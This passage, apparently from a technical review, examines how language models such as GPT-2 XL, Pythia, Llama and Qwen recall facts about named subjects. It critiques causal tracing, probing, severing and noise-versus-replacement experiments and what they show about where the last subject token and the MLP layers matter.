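The same two steps occurred in all twelve models they tested, from eight families. Models with rotary position encoding, which represents relative positions inside attention, needed 1 to 5 layers to close 80% of the gap, while models with learned position embeddings at the input, as in GPT-2, needed 5 to 10. If GPT-2 XL follows the slower pattern for names, it would still be combining their tokens several layers into the network. That would be consistent with a causal tracing peak as late as layer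 15, although enrichment after the name is complete could also make the peak later.

But Busigin and Pinter didn't test names. Their method needs an intact single-token version of each word for comparison, and names like "The Space Needle" don't have one. Combining the tokens of a name may also be a different task. "Po" and "or" are fragments of a word that the model already has an embedding for, while "Space" and "Needle" are words with their own meanings, which together don't describe a tower in Seattle.

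### From an athlete's name to a sport

*Fact Finding*, a series of posts by Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), examines how Pythia 2.8B, an open 32-layer model, recalls which sport an athlete plays. The prompts gave one example about the golfer Tiger Woods and then a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The 1,500 athletes all played baseball, basketball or American football, and the model gave each one's correct sport a probability above 50%. Athletes' names are a good test of how the model combines tokens because many people share the first name "Michael" or the surname "Jordan", and often neither part alone determines the sport.

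This work led to a three-stage account. Attention in layers 0 and 1 combines the parts of the name at its last token. The MLP layers from 2 to 6 convert the result into a representation of the athlete. Attention heads in the middle and later layers then read the sport from that representation and pass it to the end of the prompt.

The last stage is simple. One attention head in layer 16 contributes much of the answer, and the Google DeepMind team used its weights to build a linear classifier. For each sport, the classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, then picks the sport with the highest sum. The team replaced everything from layer 16 at the end of the name onwards with this classifier, and it still gave the right sport for 98% of the athletes. When they applied it to earlier layers, it was right about 90% of the time at layer 6, and its accuracy had mostly levelled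 off by layer 8.

They also tested which parts of the network the lookup needs. Removing the attention layers from layer 2 onwards left the sport nearly as easy to read, but removing attention in layer 0 or 1 ruined the result. Most of the transfer between name tokens is therefore over by the time the lookup starts. The text before the name also mattered little. When the model was given just "George Brett" after a start-of-text marker, the classifier could usually still read the sport from the resulting state. With both the later attention layers and the preceding text removed, accuracy was 85% at layer 6 and rose to 94% with more MLP layers included, compared with about 33% for guessing among three sports.

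The result without context makes Meng and colleagues' hypothesis more plausible because it shows that a model can retrieve an attribute as soon as the name appears, before the prompt specifies which attribute is needed.

For names with one token for the first name and one for the surname, the combining stage became simpler still. The Google DeepMind team could replace it with a sum of two vectors and a constant, with only a modest loss of accuracy:

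state(first, last) = A(first) + B(last) + c

A and B are fixed tables with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. They differ, so the sum distinguishes "Duncan" as a first name from "Duncan" as a surname. The sum contains both parts of the name, but a linear classifier can't reliably read the sport from it. Any such classifier gives each name a score of the same form, with one number for the first name, one for the surname and a constant. It follows that

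score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

Jordan and Duncan both played basketball, so the two scores on the left should be high. But then at least one of the invented names on the right must score at least as high as the average of those two scores. A purely additive system therefore can't learn the real players without also treating at least one invented name as a basketball player.

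The nonlinear function in an MLP layer removes this restriction. For example, a neuron could add 1 if the first name is Michael and 1 if the surname is Jordan, subtract 1.5, and replace any negative result with zero. It would output 0.5 for Michael Jordan and zero for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. Later computation can connect that output to basketball.

Nanda and colleagues found that the early MLP layers build on each other's outputs, and that the neurons that matter for one fact about Michael Jordan are mostly not the ones that matter for another. They therefore rejected the hypothesis that neurons in these layers detect a combination of raw name tokens and immediately output every fact about the person. They couldn't explain how the five layers carry out the lookup, and suspect that memorised facts may have too little structure for a neat explanation.

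Nanda and colleagues also removed components and traced their effects on the answer, which provides stronger evidence for the three stages than a classifier alone could. But the evidence covers only three sports in one model, and only athletes for whom that model was confident and correct. Nanda and colleagues describe the wider account of factual recall as an extrapolation, broadly supported by other work.

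### Adding attributes to the subject

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined a much wider range of facts, including in GPT-2 XL, the model that produced the main causal tracing result. They used 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and 1,199 for GPT-J. Like Liu and colleagues, they applied the model's final step early to turn hidden states into rankings of the vocabulary, then looked at the top 50 tokens. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark".

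To measure this across many subjects, Geva and colleagues collected Wikipedia paragraphs that mention each subject, removed common words and short fragments, and kept the remaining tokens as a list of likely attributes. In GPT-2 XL, these lists had 1,154 tokens on average. The attributes rate is the share of the top 50 tokens that appear on the subject's list:

attributes rate = (top 50 tokens that are on the list) / 50

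At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%. From the middle layers on, it was well above the rate at the first subject token, the token after the subject and the last prompt token. The model can also attend to the whole name from the token after the subject, yet it collects fewer attributes there.

The name's own tokens supply only a small part of this. For each subject in GPT-2 XL, the best single token embedding had an average rate of 19.3%, and the average of all its embeddings only 4.1%. The layers must add the rest. To find the source, Geva and colleagues zeroed the outputs of ten neighbouring MLP layers at the last subject token and measured the attributes rate at layer 40. Removing the early MLP layers reduced the rate by about 88%, while removing attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

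Two differences between the experiments can explain why removing attention had only a small effect on the attributes rate, while removing the first attention layers was disastrous in the athlete experiments. First, the attributes rate counts any related word, and the last token alone can bring up many of these, especially if it is a distinctive surname. Naming an athlete's sport requires identifying the right person. Second, Geva and colleagues removed ten layers at a time, so when they removed the earliest ones, later attention layers could still bring in the rest of the name.

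A high attributes rate also doesn't mean that the model has retrieved correct facts. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The last two can count towards the rate if they appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about him. The rate measures association with the subject, which includes facts but is much broader.

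Timing is another complication. At layer 25 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for the ice hockey player Mark Messier included words like "Jr", "era" and "senior". "Hockey" and "NHL" appeared among the examples from layer 35, but causal tracing effects peak at layer 15. The information may be present earlier in a form that the final step can't yet translate into words. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that their method of reading hidden states is only approximate, especially in early layers. They doubt that this explains the whole rise, partly because the rate keeps increasing in the last few layers, where the approximation is better. In the athlete experiments, the classifier could identify the sport by layer 6 of 32, so how early a fact seems to appear depends on the method, the model and the kind of fact.

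The attributes rate is correlational. To test whether recall depends on the enrichment, Geva and colleagues gave later attention layers outdated versions of the subject's hidden states, taken from the embeddings or from layers 1, 5, 10 or 20. They counted how often an attention layer's output at the end of the prompt had the right answer as its top token. With early versions, this happened up to 50% less often, so the processing between those early states and the later attention layers contributes to recall. However, they replaced the states at all the subject tokens, so this test alone doesn't show that the last token is responsible.

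When the right answer ranked first in an attention layer's output, it ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own hidden state, out of roughly 50,000 tokens. Attention therefore also does more than copy a finished answer from the name. The state at "le" may contain "Seattle" among many other associations, and the model may choose between them later, when the relation is available.

### What the last token loses

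Even if the last subject token represents the whole subject, the individual tokens in the name quickly become hard to recover from its hidden state. Feucht and colleagues trained probes, which here are linear classifiers, to take a hidden state from Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B and predict the token at that position or one nearby. At most positions, the probes could still identify the current and preceding tokens through much of the early network. At the last token of a CounterFact subject, their accuracy fell sharply within the early layers. For "Star Wars", a probe soon can no longer identify "Star" and "Wars" from the state at "Wars". Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure, and they saw it for 5,063 prompts in Llama 2 and 5,495 in Llama 3.

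The same drop occurred at the last token of words split into several tokens and of names in Wikipedia articles. It was weaker or absent at the first and middle tokens of a subject. When a subject had only one token, the probes still recovered the preceding token nearly every time. This fits with detokenization, since a single-token subject has nothing to combine. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the separate tokens as it forms a representation of the whole.

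Overwriting is an interpretation of the probe results, because a linear probe can also fail when the information is still present in another form. Erasure is also an unreliable sign that a model has combined tokens into a word or name. When Feucht and colleagues searched Wikipedia text for sequences with strong erasure, 44.9% of the sequences they found in Llama 2 were multi-token words or names, compared with only 5% in Llama 3. In both models, the search missed nearly all the multi-token words and names in the text.

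Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested more directly how much of a name its last token retains. They took names from a standard collection of labelled news text and extracted the hidden state at the last token. For each layer, they trained a single input vector to prompt the model to write out the name, then gave the model only this vector and the extracted state. The best models, including Pythia 6.9B and Phi-2, reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly. Phi-2 reached 93% when it could also copy from the original text.

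Morand and colleagues conclude that the last token does not generally store the complete name, and present this as a challenge to the accounts of Meng and colleagues and of Geva and colleagues. This is a fair objection to the idea that one vector holds everything in the name, but recalling a fact doesn't require the exact spelling. If the model wrote "New York City" for "NYC", the test would count it as an error, even though the state had identified the city. Morand and colleagues note that many failed attempts were close in meaning to the original name. Token erasure also fits this explanation, since a state can lose the individual tokens and keep what they refer to.

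Their control experiment supports a special role for the ends of names. They repeated the training with random three-token sequences from the same text. Phi-2 could reproduce only 9% of these from the last token, and only 19% even with the text available. The mask gives the last token of a random sequence the same access to earlier tokens as the last token of a name has, so the far better result for names must come from something the model has learned.

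A name's frequency in the training data affected the results more than its number of tokens. Causal tracing uses only facts that the model already gets right, so it probably over-represents well-known subjects. For a rare name, the state at the last token may be less complete, and restoring it might recover less of the correct answer's probability than the average for GPT-2 XL.

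## What the first and middle subject tokens contribute

The earlier tokens of a name can affect the answer in several ways. In "The Space Needle", "Space" mainly provides information for the last token to combine with its own. In "Windows Media Player", the first word is enough to identify the product's maker, and the model may look up the answer before it reaches "Player". A Japanese-sounding name can also lead a model to guess that a person is Japanese, even if the person doesn't exist. These cases produce different causal traces, but averaging over 1,000 facts blends them together.

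### Pieces of a name

If the earlier tokens mainly supply pieces of the subject's name, attention at the last subject token should matter in the first few layers, where it collects them. Meng and colleagues found this effect in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, where it was more apparent than in GPT-2 XL. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) also reports it for GPT-J and suggests that this early attention recognises the name and groups its tokens.

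Meng and colleagues suggest that the effect is clearer in these models because they have fewer layers, so attention has to read the whole name in one or two layers. This is plausible for GPT-J but less so for GPT-NeoX, which has almost as many layers as GPT-2 XL. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 17 models and found no clear attention effect at the last subject token in GPT-2 Small or GPT-2 Medium, which have only 12 and 24 layers, so the number of layers can't be the whole explanation.

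Choe and colleagues also traced four models on 100 prompts with single-token subjects, which have no earlier subject tokens. In all four models, the effect at the token right after the subject increased. They suggest that a model normally accumulates knowledge across the tokens of a name and consolidates it at the last one, but that a single token is not enough for this, so the model does some of the processing at the next position.

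The shift could also happen because "Apple", like "Space", may be the start of a longer name, such as "Apple Music". Some of the factual recall may therefore not happen until the next token. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and the single-token prompts also differed from the originals in their subjects and wording.

### Names that settle the answer early

In their appendix, Meng and colleagues show several traces in which the last subject token isn't decisive. When GPT-2 XL is prompted for the company behind Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", and the last words of the name matter little. Some of the information also seems to pass through attention at "Media". For the Tokyo headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token is "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the model seems to rely mainly on "Madame".

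Meng and colleagues examined the last two names in more detail and found that single hidden states at "Mitsubishi" and "Madame" had strong effects, while the states at the end of each name had weak ones. For one of the names, restoring the last token made the right answer less likely than leaving that token noisy.

NTFS, a file system developed by Microsoft, differs from these names. Its prompt is very similar to the one about Windows Media Player and has the same answer, but the MLP layers at the last letter of the acronym are decisive. In another trace, the model has low confidence and no part of the name is decisive. Its prediction that the subject plays the piano seems to come from the word "performing" in the prompt.

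Apart from the piano case, these traces suggest that the effect is strongest where the name so far settles the answer. "Windows" is enough to suggest Microsoft, while the first letters of "NTFS" could begin many other acronyms. "Madame" doesn't identify the woman, but it makes a French city a good guess. This pattern is an inference from a few examples that Meng and colleagues selected to show exceptions, and they don't report how many of the 1,000 facts fit it.

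The rule also implies that the peak should depend on the question. "Mitsubishi" may be enough to get the headquarters right but not the founding year, because Mitsubishi companies were founded in different years. If the name comes first in both prompts, its hidden states are the same in both, so a peak that moved from "Mitsubishi" to "Electric" would only show which state was useful for the answer.

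These exceptions are also evidence that the last token doesn't always collect everything useful from the name. Attention at "Electric" can read "Mitsubishi", so the state there could also encode Tokyo. Since restoring that state has little effect, either it contains little information about the location or the later layers don't use that information.

Even if a token is enough to determine the answer, the model doesn't necessarily look up the answer at that token. Meng and colleagues describe a decisive MLP lookup at "Windows", which would mean the model retrieves "Microsoft" before reading the rest of the name. But as with "le", the restored outputs might only identify the word, with a later step supplying "Microsoft".

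Attention heads could do this without any MLP lookup. Each head has a matrix that converts what it reads into what it writes. Geva and colleagues used these matrices in GPT-2 XL to find which output tokens a given input token promotes. For "iPod Classic", they found a head in layer 37 that maps "iPod" to "Apple". For the theologian Philippus van Limborch, a head in layer 44 maps "van" to "Dutch", "Netherlands" and "Amsterdam". Another head, which supplies the answer for at least a tenth of their prompts, maps "Sven" to "Swedish", but also to "Norwegian" and "Danish".

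The weights link individual name tokens directly to likely answers, and some of these links are closer to stereotypes than to facts about a person. However, the analysis uses the tokens' embeddings, so it doesn't show which position the head reads from. For example, the head might read traces of "iPod" from the hidden state at "Classic".

### Averages and negative effects

An average over many facts can't show whether a small effect at the first token is common or comes from a few exceptions. Suppose that in 800 out of 1,000 facts, restoring the last name token gains 10 points and restoring the first gains nothing, while in the other 200 the reverse is true. The averages are 8 points for the last token and 2 for the first, the same as if every fact gained 8 points at the last token and 2 at the first. Narrow confidence intervals can't distinguish these cases, because they only show how precisely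 the average is known.

A decisive middle token is even harder to see because a long name can have several middle tokens, and if only one matters, the others lower the group's average.

The negative average effects before the last subject token in GPT-NeoX are also hard to interpret. Meng and colleagues note that some effects are stronger in very large models, but don't explain the negative averages.

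Part of a name may steer the model towards a wrong answer. When the whole name is noisy, the model may still give Seattle some probability because it is a large American city. A clean "Space" followed by noise might shift some of that probability to Houston, which has a space centre. A larger model may have learned more such associations and respond more strongly to them.

Another possibility is that mixing clean and noisy vectors disrupts later layers, whatever the clean token means. An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by checking which wrong answers become more likely when "Space" is clean. A rise in the probability of "Houston" would support the first explanation, while a rise in unrelated words would support the second. Results for individual facts would also help, since large losses on a few could make the average negative even if most facts gained slightly.

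### Guesses based on a name

A model can answer correctly without recalling the fact. It may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it recalls the author's birthplace, or because her name sounds Swedish. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRISM, a method for telling these cases apart, and uses it to build datasets for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B.

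They first checked whether the model was completing a fact at all, for example by naming a place when the prompt asked for one. To measure confidence, they reworded each prompt and counted how often the same answer appeared among the model's top three predictions. Finally, they looked for shortcuts that could explain the answer:

- The answer may overlap with the name, as when the model says that Olre Hellspirit comes from "Hell".
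- The name may suggest a place. To detect this, they asked the model in which city or country the name is common, and checked whether its answer to the original prompt was among the top ten predictions.
- The rest of the prompt may favour one answer whatever the subject is. To detect this, they replaced the subject with a word like "He" or "It" and checked whether the same answer was still among the top ten.

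The checks give four groups of prompts, with these results for GPT-2 XL:

| Group | Selection | Example | Main result of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Well-known subject, correct answer for at least five wordings, no shortcut found | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → Singapore | Clear peak at the last subject token in middle layers |
| Heuristics | Invented subject, same answer for at least five wordings, one type of shortcut found | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → Japan | No position is decisive |
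| Guesswork | Obscure subject, answer appears for only one wording | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → Russia | Strong effect at the last prompt token in late layers |
| Generic completion | Wikipedia sentence whose next word is unlikely to complete a fact | "Nara also enjoyed success in the" → singles | Strong effect at the last prompt token in late layers |

Saynova and colleagues traced 1,000 prompts from each group and reached the same conclusions for both Llama models. They plotted the first, middle and last subject tokens separately, but describe a decisive early site only at the last subject token, and only for exact recall. The last subject token still mattered more in the heuristics group than in generic completion.

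To keep confident predictions from dominating the results, they divided each indirect effect by the damage that the noise had done:

normalised effect = [P(answer, restored) − P(answer, corrupted)] / |P(answer, clean) − P(answer, corrupted)|

A value of 1 means the restoration undid all the damage. If the noise hardly changes the probability, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can become huge, so it was limited to values between −1 and 1.

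The flat trace for heuristics is roughly what one would expect if the model uses clues from several tokens. Both "Hirashima" and "Hideyoshi" suggest Japan, so restoring either could recover some of the answer's probability. But the group also contains prompts where the name hardly matters. For example, GPT-2 XL predicts that "Balo Windhair" is a citizen of Canada because of the prompt's wording. The trace averages over both kinds of prompt, so it is weak evidence about how the model guesses from names.

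Saynova and colleagues traced answers suggested by the prompt separately from answers suggested by the name. The last prompt token was more important, relative to the last subject token, for answers suggested by the prompt. They also blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the subject, which made the answer more likely when the prompt suggested it and slightly less likely when the name did. That decrease is surprisingly small if the model needs the name for its guess. Some of the information from the name may reach the end of the prompt through other tokens or in layers where attention wasn't blocked, but Saynova and colleagues say the weak effects need further analysis.

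The peak for exact recall is good evidence that the early site at the last subject token is related to remembered facts, but recall alone may not explain the difference between the groups. The heuristics group uses invented names and the exact recall group uses well-known subjects, so the groups also differ in familiarity. For GPT-2 XL, the exact recall group has 1,322 prompts but only 191 different facts, so many traces test the same fact in different words. The main results also come from the predictions with the highest probabilities in each group. For those with the lowest probabilities, the last prompt token had larger effects.

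Saynova and colleagues then traced a mixture of 330 exact recall prompts, 340 heuristics prompts and 330 guesswork prompts. The average again peaked at the last subject token, although about two-thirds of the prompts came from groups that don't show this peak clearly on their own. The peak was more pronounced without normalisation, because the model tends to give higher probabilities to facts it recalls.

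This doesn't prove that the original average was such a mixture, so they also examined 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Their checks found a possible shortcut in 510 of them. The wording suggested the answer in 335, the name did in 155, and both did in 20. About 478 prompts had a fairly well-known subject and no detected shortcut, which makes them the best candidates for exact recall.

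The check for names probably overstates how often the model guesses. Most people have names that are common in their own country, so the check will also flag many people whose nationality the model has learned. By these counts, it flagged 175 of the 205 prompts it could test, or 85%, though the paper gives the share as 92.5%.

For some prompts, adding noise to the subject hardly hurts the prediction, which is stronger evidence of shortcuts in the wording. One prompt ends with "plays the sport of ice", which leaves little doubt that the next word is "hockey". For 22 of the 1,209 prompts, noise on the subject made the original answer more likely. In such cases, tracing can't show much about any name token, because the noise did no damage to repair.

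Part of a name can also lead a model to treat an invented person as a real one. GPT-2 XL consistently gave philosophy as the field of "Nina Schopenhauer" and anthropology as that of "Roch Chagnon". Saynova and colleagues suspect it confused them with the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. The surname, which comes last, seems to be enough here. A strong effect at the last subject token therefore doesn't always mean the model has combined the whole name.

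### Changing one name token at a time

The most direct way to measure what "Space" contributes would be to add noise to that token alone and leave "The", "Need" and "le" clean. No published causal tracing study appears to do this for facts. Choe and colleagues added noise to the whole subject, as did *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026). The 2024 paper found the first subject token nearly as important as the last in mT5, which has a bidirectional encoder.

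Geva and colleagues ran the closest test, blocking attention instead of adding noise. In GPT-2 XL, they let the last prompt token attend to only one of the subject tokens. The answer's probability typically fell by 50% to 100% when that token was the first or second-to-last in the subject, but the prediction usually stayed intact when it was the last.

So the end of the prompt usually doesn't need to attend directly to the earlier name tokens. This fits the idea that those tokens mainly supply information to the last name token. But the test doesn't measure how important that information is, because it left attention within the name intact, and the last name token could still attend to all the others.

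In GPT-style models, the first position in the text can affect the prediction regardless of which word is there, which complicates any test of the first subject token. Geva and colleagues found that blocking the last prompt token from attending to this position often damages the prediction. Blocking attention to the whole subject reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%, but by only up to 40% when the first position was left unblocked. In a prompt that begins with "Windows Media Player", an effect at "Windows" may therefore come partly from its position. Putting a few neutral words before the subject would help separate the effect of the token from that of its position.

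## How far the middle-layer MLP peak depends on the measurement

Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network account for most of the effect at the last subject token. Restoring a single hidden state can't show this, because the state contains everything that the attention and MLP layers have added so far. To separate their effects, an experimenter has to restore the output of one kind of layer and leave the other alone. The experimenter also has to choose how many layers to restore at once, how to corrupt the subject's name and how to score the answer. Each choice affects the size of the MLP peak, and some also affect how the last subject token compares with the tokens before it.

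### Restoring ten layers together

Restoring the output of one MLP layer at "le" had almost no effect in GPT-2 XL. The MLP layers above it still computed their outputs from a mostly noisy vector, so one clean output was a small part of the sum. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time. The result plotted at layer l comes from restoring layers l − 4 to l + 5, or fewer layers near the ends of the network.

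At the last subject token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 percentage points, with a window centred on layer 17 that covers layers 13 to 22. The attention effect at the same token peaked at 1.6 points. The total effect is 18.6 points, so restoring ten clean MLP outputs recovers about a third of the probability lost to the noise. Choosing the best window for each prompt often recovers much more. When Meng and colleagues did this, the answer's probability rose to 23.6% on average, close to the clean run's 27.0%.

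Restoring the MLP outputs in layers 13 to 22 is enough to bring back part of the answer, while restoring the attention outputs in those layers mostly isn't. But these figures don't mean that MLP layers contribute four times as much as attention. A clean MLP output is computed from a clean input, which includes whatever attention has already collected from "The", "Space" and "Need", so restoring the output also restores the benefit of that earlier attention. Restoring the attention outputs has no such advantage if attention finished collecting the name several layers earlier.

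A window of ten layers also makes the location less precise. If only layer 15 mattered, every window that included it would show an effect, and those windows are centred on layers 10 to 19.

Zhang and Nanda tested how much of the peak comes from restoring the layers jointly. They restored the MLP outputs at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL one layer at a time and added up the effects of neighbouring layers. If the layers acted independently, this sum would equal the effect of restoring the same layers together. With Gaussian noise and with probability as the score, as in the original experiments, the joint peak was clearly higher:

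| Layers in the window | Joint peak divided by summed peak |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

For other combinations of window size, corruption and score, the peak from restoring a window of layers together was typically at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects. Restoring one layer at a time gave only a weak peak, at layer 15.

For ten layers, then, the separate effects add up to about 63% of the joint peak. Joint restoration makes the peak larger, but many small contributions account for most of its height, which fits the view that information about the subject accumulates over several layers.

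Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons for the excess. A window may keep noise out, because every MLP layer inside it adds its clean output, whatever it receives as input. Or the layers may together complete a step that none can complete alone, like the AND gate in the invented network. Their experiment can't distinguish between these reasons. Zhang and Nanda recommend restoring single layers first, using windows only if the single-layer effects are small, and treating any window result as a property of the whole window.

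### Freezing the MLP layers

Meng and colleagues also tested the MLP layers in a way that needs no windows. In this "severing" test, they first stored all the MLP outputs at one token in the corrupted run. They then restored a single hidden state at that token, as in an ordinary trace, but replaced the MLP outputs in all the layers above it with the stored ones. If the experimenter restores the state at "le" after layer l, the state at a higher layer m becomes

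state(m) = clean state(l) + attention outputs (l + 1 to m) + corrupted MLP outputs (l + 1 to m)

The restored vector is clean, but it can't change the outputs of the MLP layers above it. If restoring it still recovers the answer, later layers must be able to use the vector without further MLP computation at "le".

When Meng and colleagues froze the MLP layers, the restored states lost their effect in the lowest layers, but freezing made little difference in higher layers. One would expect this if the early states at "le" identify the Space Needle and the middle MLP layers turn that into information the model can use at the end of the prompt. They saw no such difference between lower and higher layers when they froze the attention layers instead.

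The window experiment shows that clean MLP outputs can partly restore the answer. The severing test shows that the effect of an early state at the last subject token depends on the MLP layers above it. The severing result is stronger evidence for the proposed mechanism, because a network that only assembled the name at "le" and looked up Seattle at the end of the prompt would depend less on those layers. It might still depend on some of them, since MLP layers also help combine the tokens of a name.

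However, the frozen outputs also affect the result. The network computed them from noised input but adds them to a clean state, and it adds more of them when the restored layer is lower. None are left after layer 47, so the gap between the ordinary and severed traces must close by the top of the network. This alone could account for some of the transition.

The attention version is a poor control for this problem, even though it also adds more corrupted outputs to lower layers, because attention only runs left to right. When the experimenter restores "le", the last subject token, the states at "The", "Space" and "Need" remain exactly as noisy as in the corrupted run, because those tokens come earlier and can't attend to "le". Attention at "le" therefore collects mostly the same noise whether or not it is frozen. Only the weights it gives to each token and what it reads from "le" itself can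 change. So freezing attention would cause little loss even in a model whose attention had collected the entire name in the clean run.

### Early attention in GPT-J and Qwen

This limitation matters for models with a strong attention effect at the last subject token. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* traced 501 facts in GPT-J with the same noise level and ten-layer windows as the GPT-2 XL study. MLP outputs again had large effects at the last subject token, in addition to the early attention effect already described.

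In the severing test, MLP and attention layers seemed to play different roles. Freezing the MLP layers at the last subject token greatly reduced the effects of early states, but the reduction was smaller after layer 8. Freezing attention left the effects unchanged. The paper concludes that MLP layers 3 to 8 are critical and that attention at this token is not an important mediator when the model recalls facts about the subject.

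The conclusion about MLP layers is reasonable, but the one about attention doesn't follow from the severing test. Restoring attention outputs supplies clean information from the earlier name tokens, so it can reveal whether attention gathers the name. Freezing attention in a run where those tokens are noisy can't reveal this. We would expect both results if early attention in GPT-J gathers the name and the MLP layers then process it.

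Choe and colleagues found the same disagreement between the two tests in a wider range of models. Their 17 models were five from the GPT family, three Llama 3 models, five Qwen 2.5 models and four smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 model. Three of these four started from a Qwen model and one from a Llama model. For each model, they sampled 100 facts that it completed correctly.

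In most of the GPT and Llama models, the early effects at the last subject token came mainly from MLP layers, though GPT-2 Large also had a clear attention effect. In the Qwen models, early attention layers also had a large effect there. Choe and colleagues summarise the Qwen result as attention contributing more than MLP layers, but in their appendix they describe the two as contributing jointly. The DeepSeek models behaved like the models they were built from, with an early attention effect in the Qwen-based ones and no clear one in the Llama-based one.

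They then looked for the layers in which the effects were most concentrated. For this they used the Gini coefficient, a measure that economists apply to incomes. It is zero if all layers contribute equally and approaches one if a single layer accounts for nearly everything. In the smaller Qwen-based models, the attention effect was concentrated in the fourth layer. Severing the most concentrated layers gave these reductions in the indirect effect:

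| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

Severing attention had the least effect in the two models where restoring it had seemed most important. Choe and colleagues attribute this to information taking other routes through the network when one attention layer is blocked. That is possible, but the noise in the name tokens is a simpler explanation. If attention at the last subject token in Qwen mostly reads earlier parts of the name, freezing it in a run where those parts are noise removes almost nothing.

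To settle this, they ran a third test without noise. Following Geva and colleagues, they set the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers and measured the attributes rate, but they also counted words with a similar meaning. Removing early MLP outputs reduced the rate substantially in the GPT models and in the smallest Llama model. Removing early attention outputs also reduced it substantially in most Qwen models. The earlier name tokens are clean in this test, so blocking attention prevents the last token from receiving information about the name from them.

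Results from two models complicate this finding. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing early attention outputs also caused a clear drop, although restoring them had shown no clear effect. The 7B Qwen-based DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results.

Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen-based models store a substantial part of their factual associations in early attention layers, but this doesn't follow from their results. Without early attention, the last token of the name receives no information from the earlier ones, so later layers can't add the right attributes, regardless of where the model stores them. In the athlete experiments with Pythia, removing the first attention layers also ruined recall, even though MLP layers carried out the lookup. A more cautious reading is that Qwen combines the tokens of the name in fewer layers or relies more on this step. Choe and colleagues consider tokenization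 and architecture as possible reasons for the difference between model families, but say the cause remains unclear.

### Gaussian noise and replaced names

All the traces above use Gaussian noise. Zhang and Nanda compared it with token replacement, which swaps in a different subject, on 145 pairs of prompts from Meng and colleagues' datasets. One pair is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" (Paris) and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of" (Kyoto). The prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens but different answers, and each serves once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. GPT-2 XL gives the correct answers an average probability of 49.0%, which is higher than its average for the 1,000 facts in the original experiment.

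Zhang and Nanda restored five neighbouring MLP outputs at a time, at the last subject token only. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 under Gaussian noise, but the peak was barely noticeable under token replacement. Across the window sizes they tried, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. The difference also appeared in GPT-2 Large. Both methods gave large effects in the first three layers, but they set these aside because the first MLP layer strongly influences GPT-2's output in any task.

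The gap didn't depend on how they scored the answer. Besides probability, they used the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts all the scores into probabilities. For the Eiffel Tower, the logit difference (LD) and the recovery are

LD = logit(Paris) − logit(Kyoto)

recovery = (LD restored − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

so that 0 means no improvement and 1 means full recovery. Noise has no natural wrong answer, so they used the one from the paired prompt.

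The larger change needed for full recovery under replacement can't by itself explain why the peak is two to five times higher under noise. After noise, the model may score Paris and Kyoto equally, while after replacement it scores Kyoto higher. The average clean logit difference is 6.85, and because every pair runs in both directions, the average corrupted difference under replacement is −6.85. Full recovery therefore requires a change of 13.7, about twice what it would be if noise left the two logits equal. But restoring MLP outputs also changes the logit difference more under replacement, since it removes outputs that favour Kyoto as well as adding ones that favour Paris. If the contributions simply added up, these two effects would cancel, and the recovery would be the same under both methods.

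Noise and replacement also remove different information. The Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji Temple are both famous buildings, so replacing one with the other preserves the kind of subject, and a layer that only identifies the subject as a landmark shows no effect in the trace. Noise removes both the kind of subject and its identity, so restoring MLP outputs could raise the probability of Paris partly by making cities in general more likely. This may contribute to the gap in probability, but it should largely cancel in the logit difference, which compares one city with another.

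Zhang and Nanda's explanation is that noise puts the model into states that did not occur in training, where its usual mechanisms can fail. Their evidence comes from the task with John and Mary in GPT-2 small. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the answer gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. Replacing a name preserved this pattern and just swapped the two names' roles. With noise, the heads split their attention between the names, 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. Under some scores, noise also made a head in the first layer look harmful to the task, although earlier work had found that this head helps.

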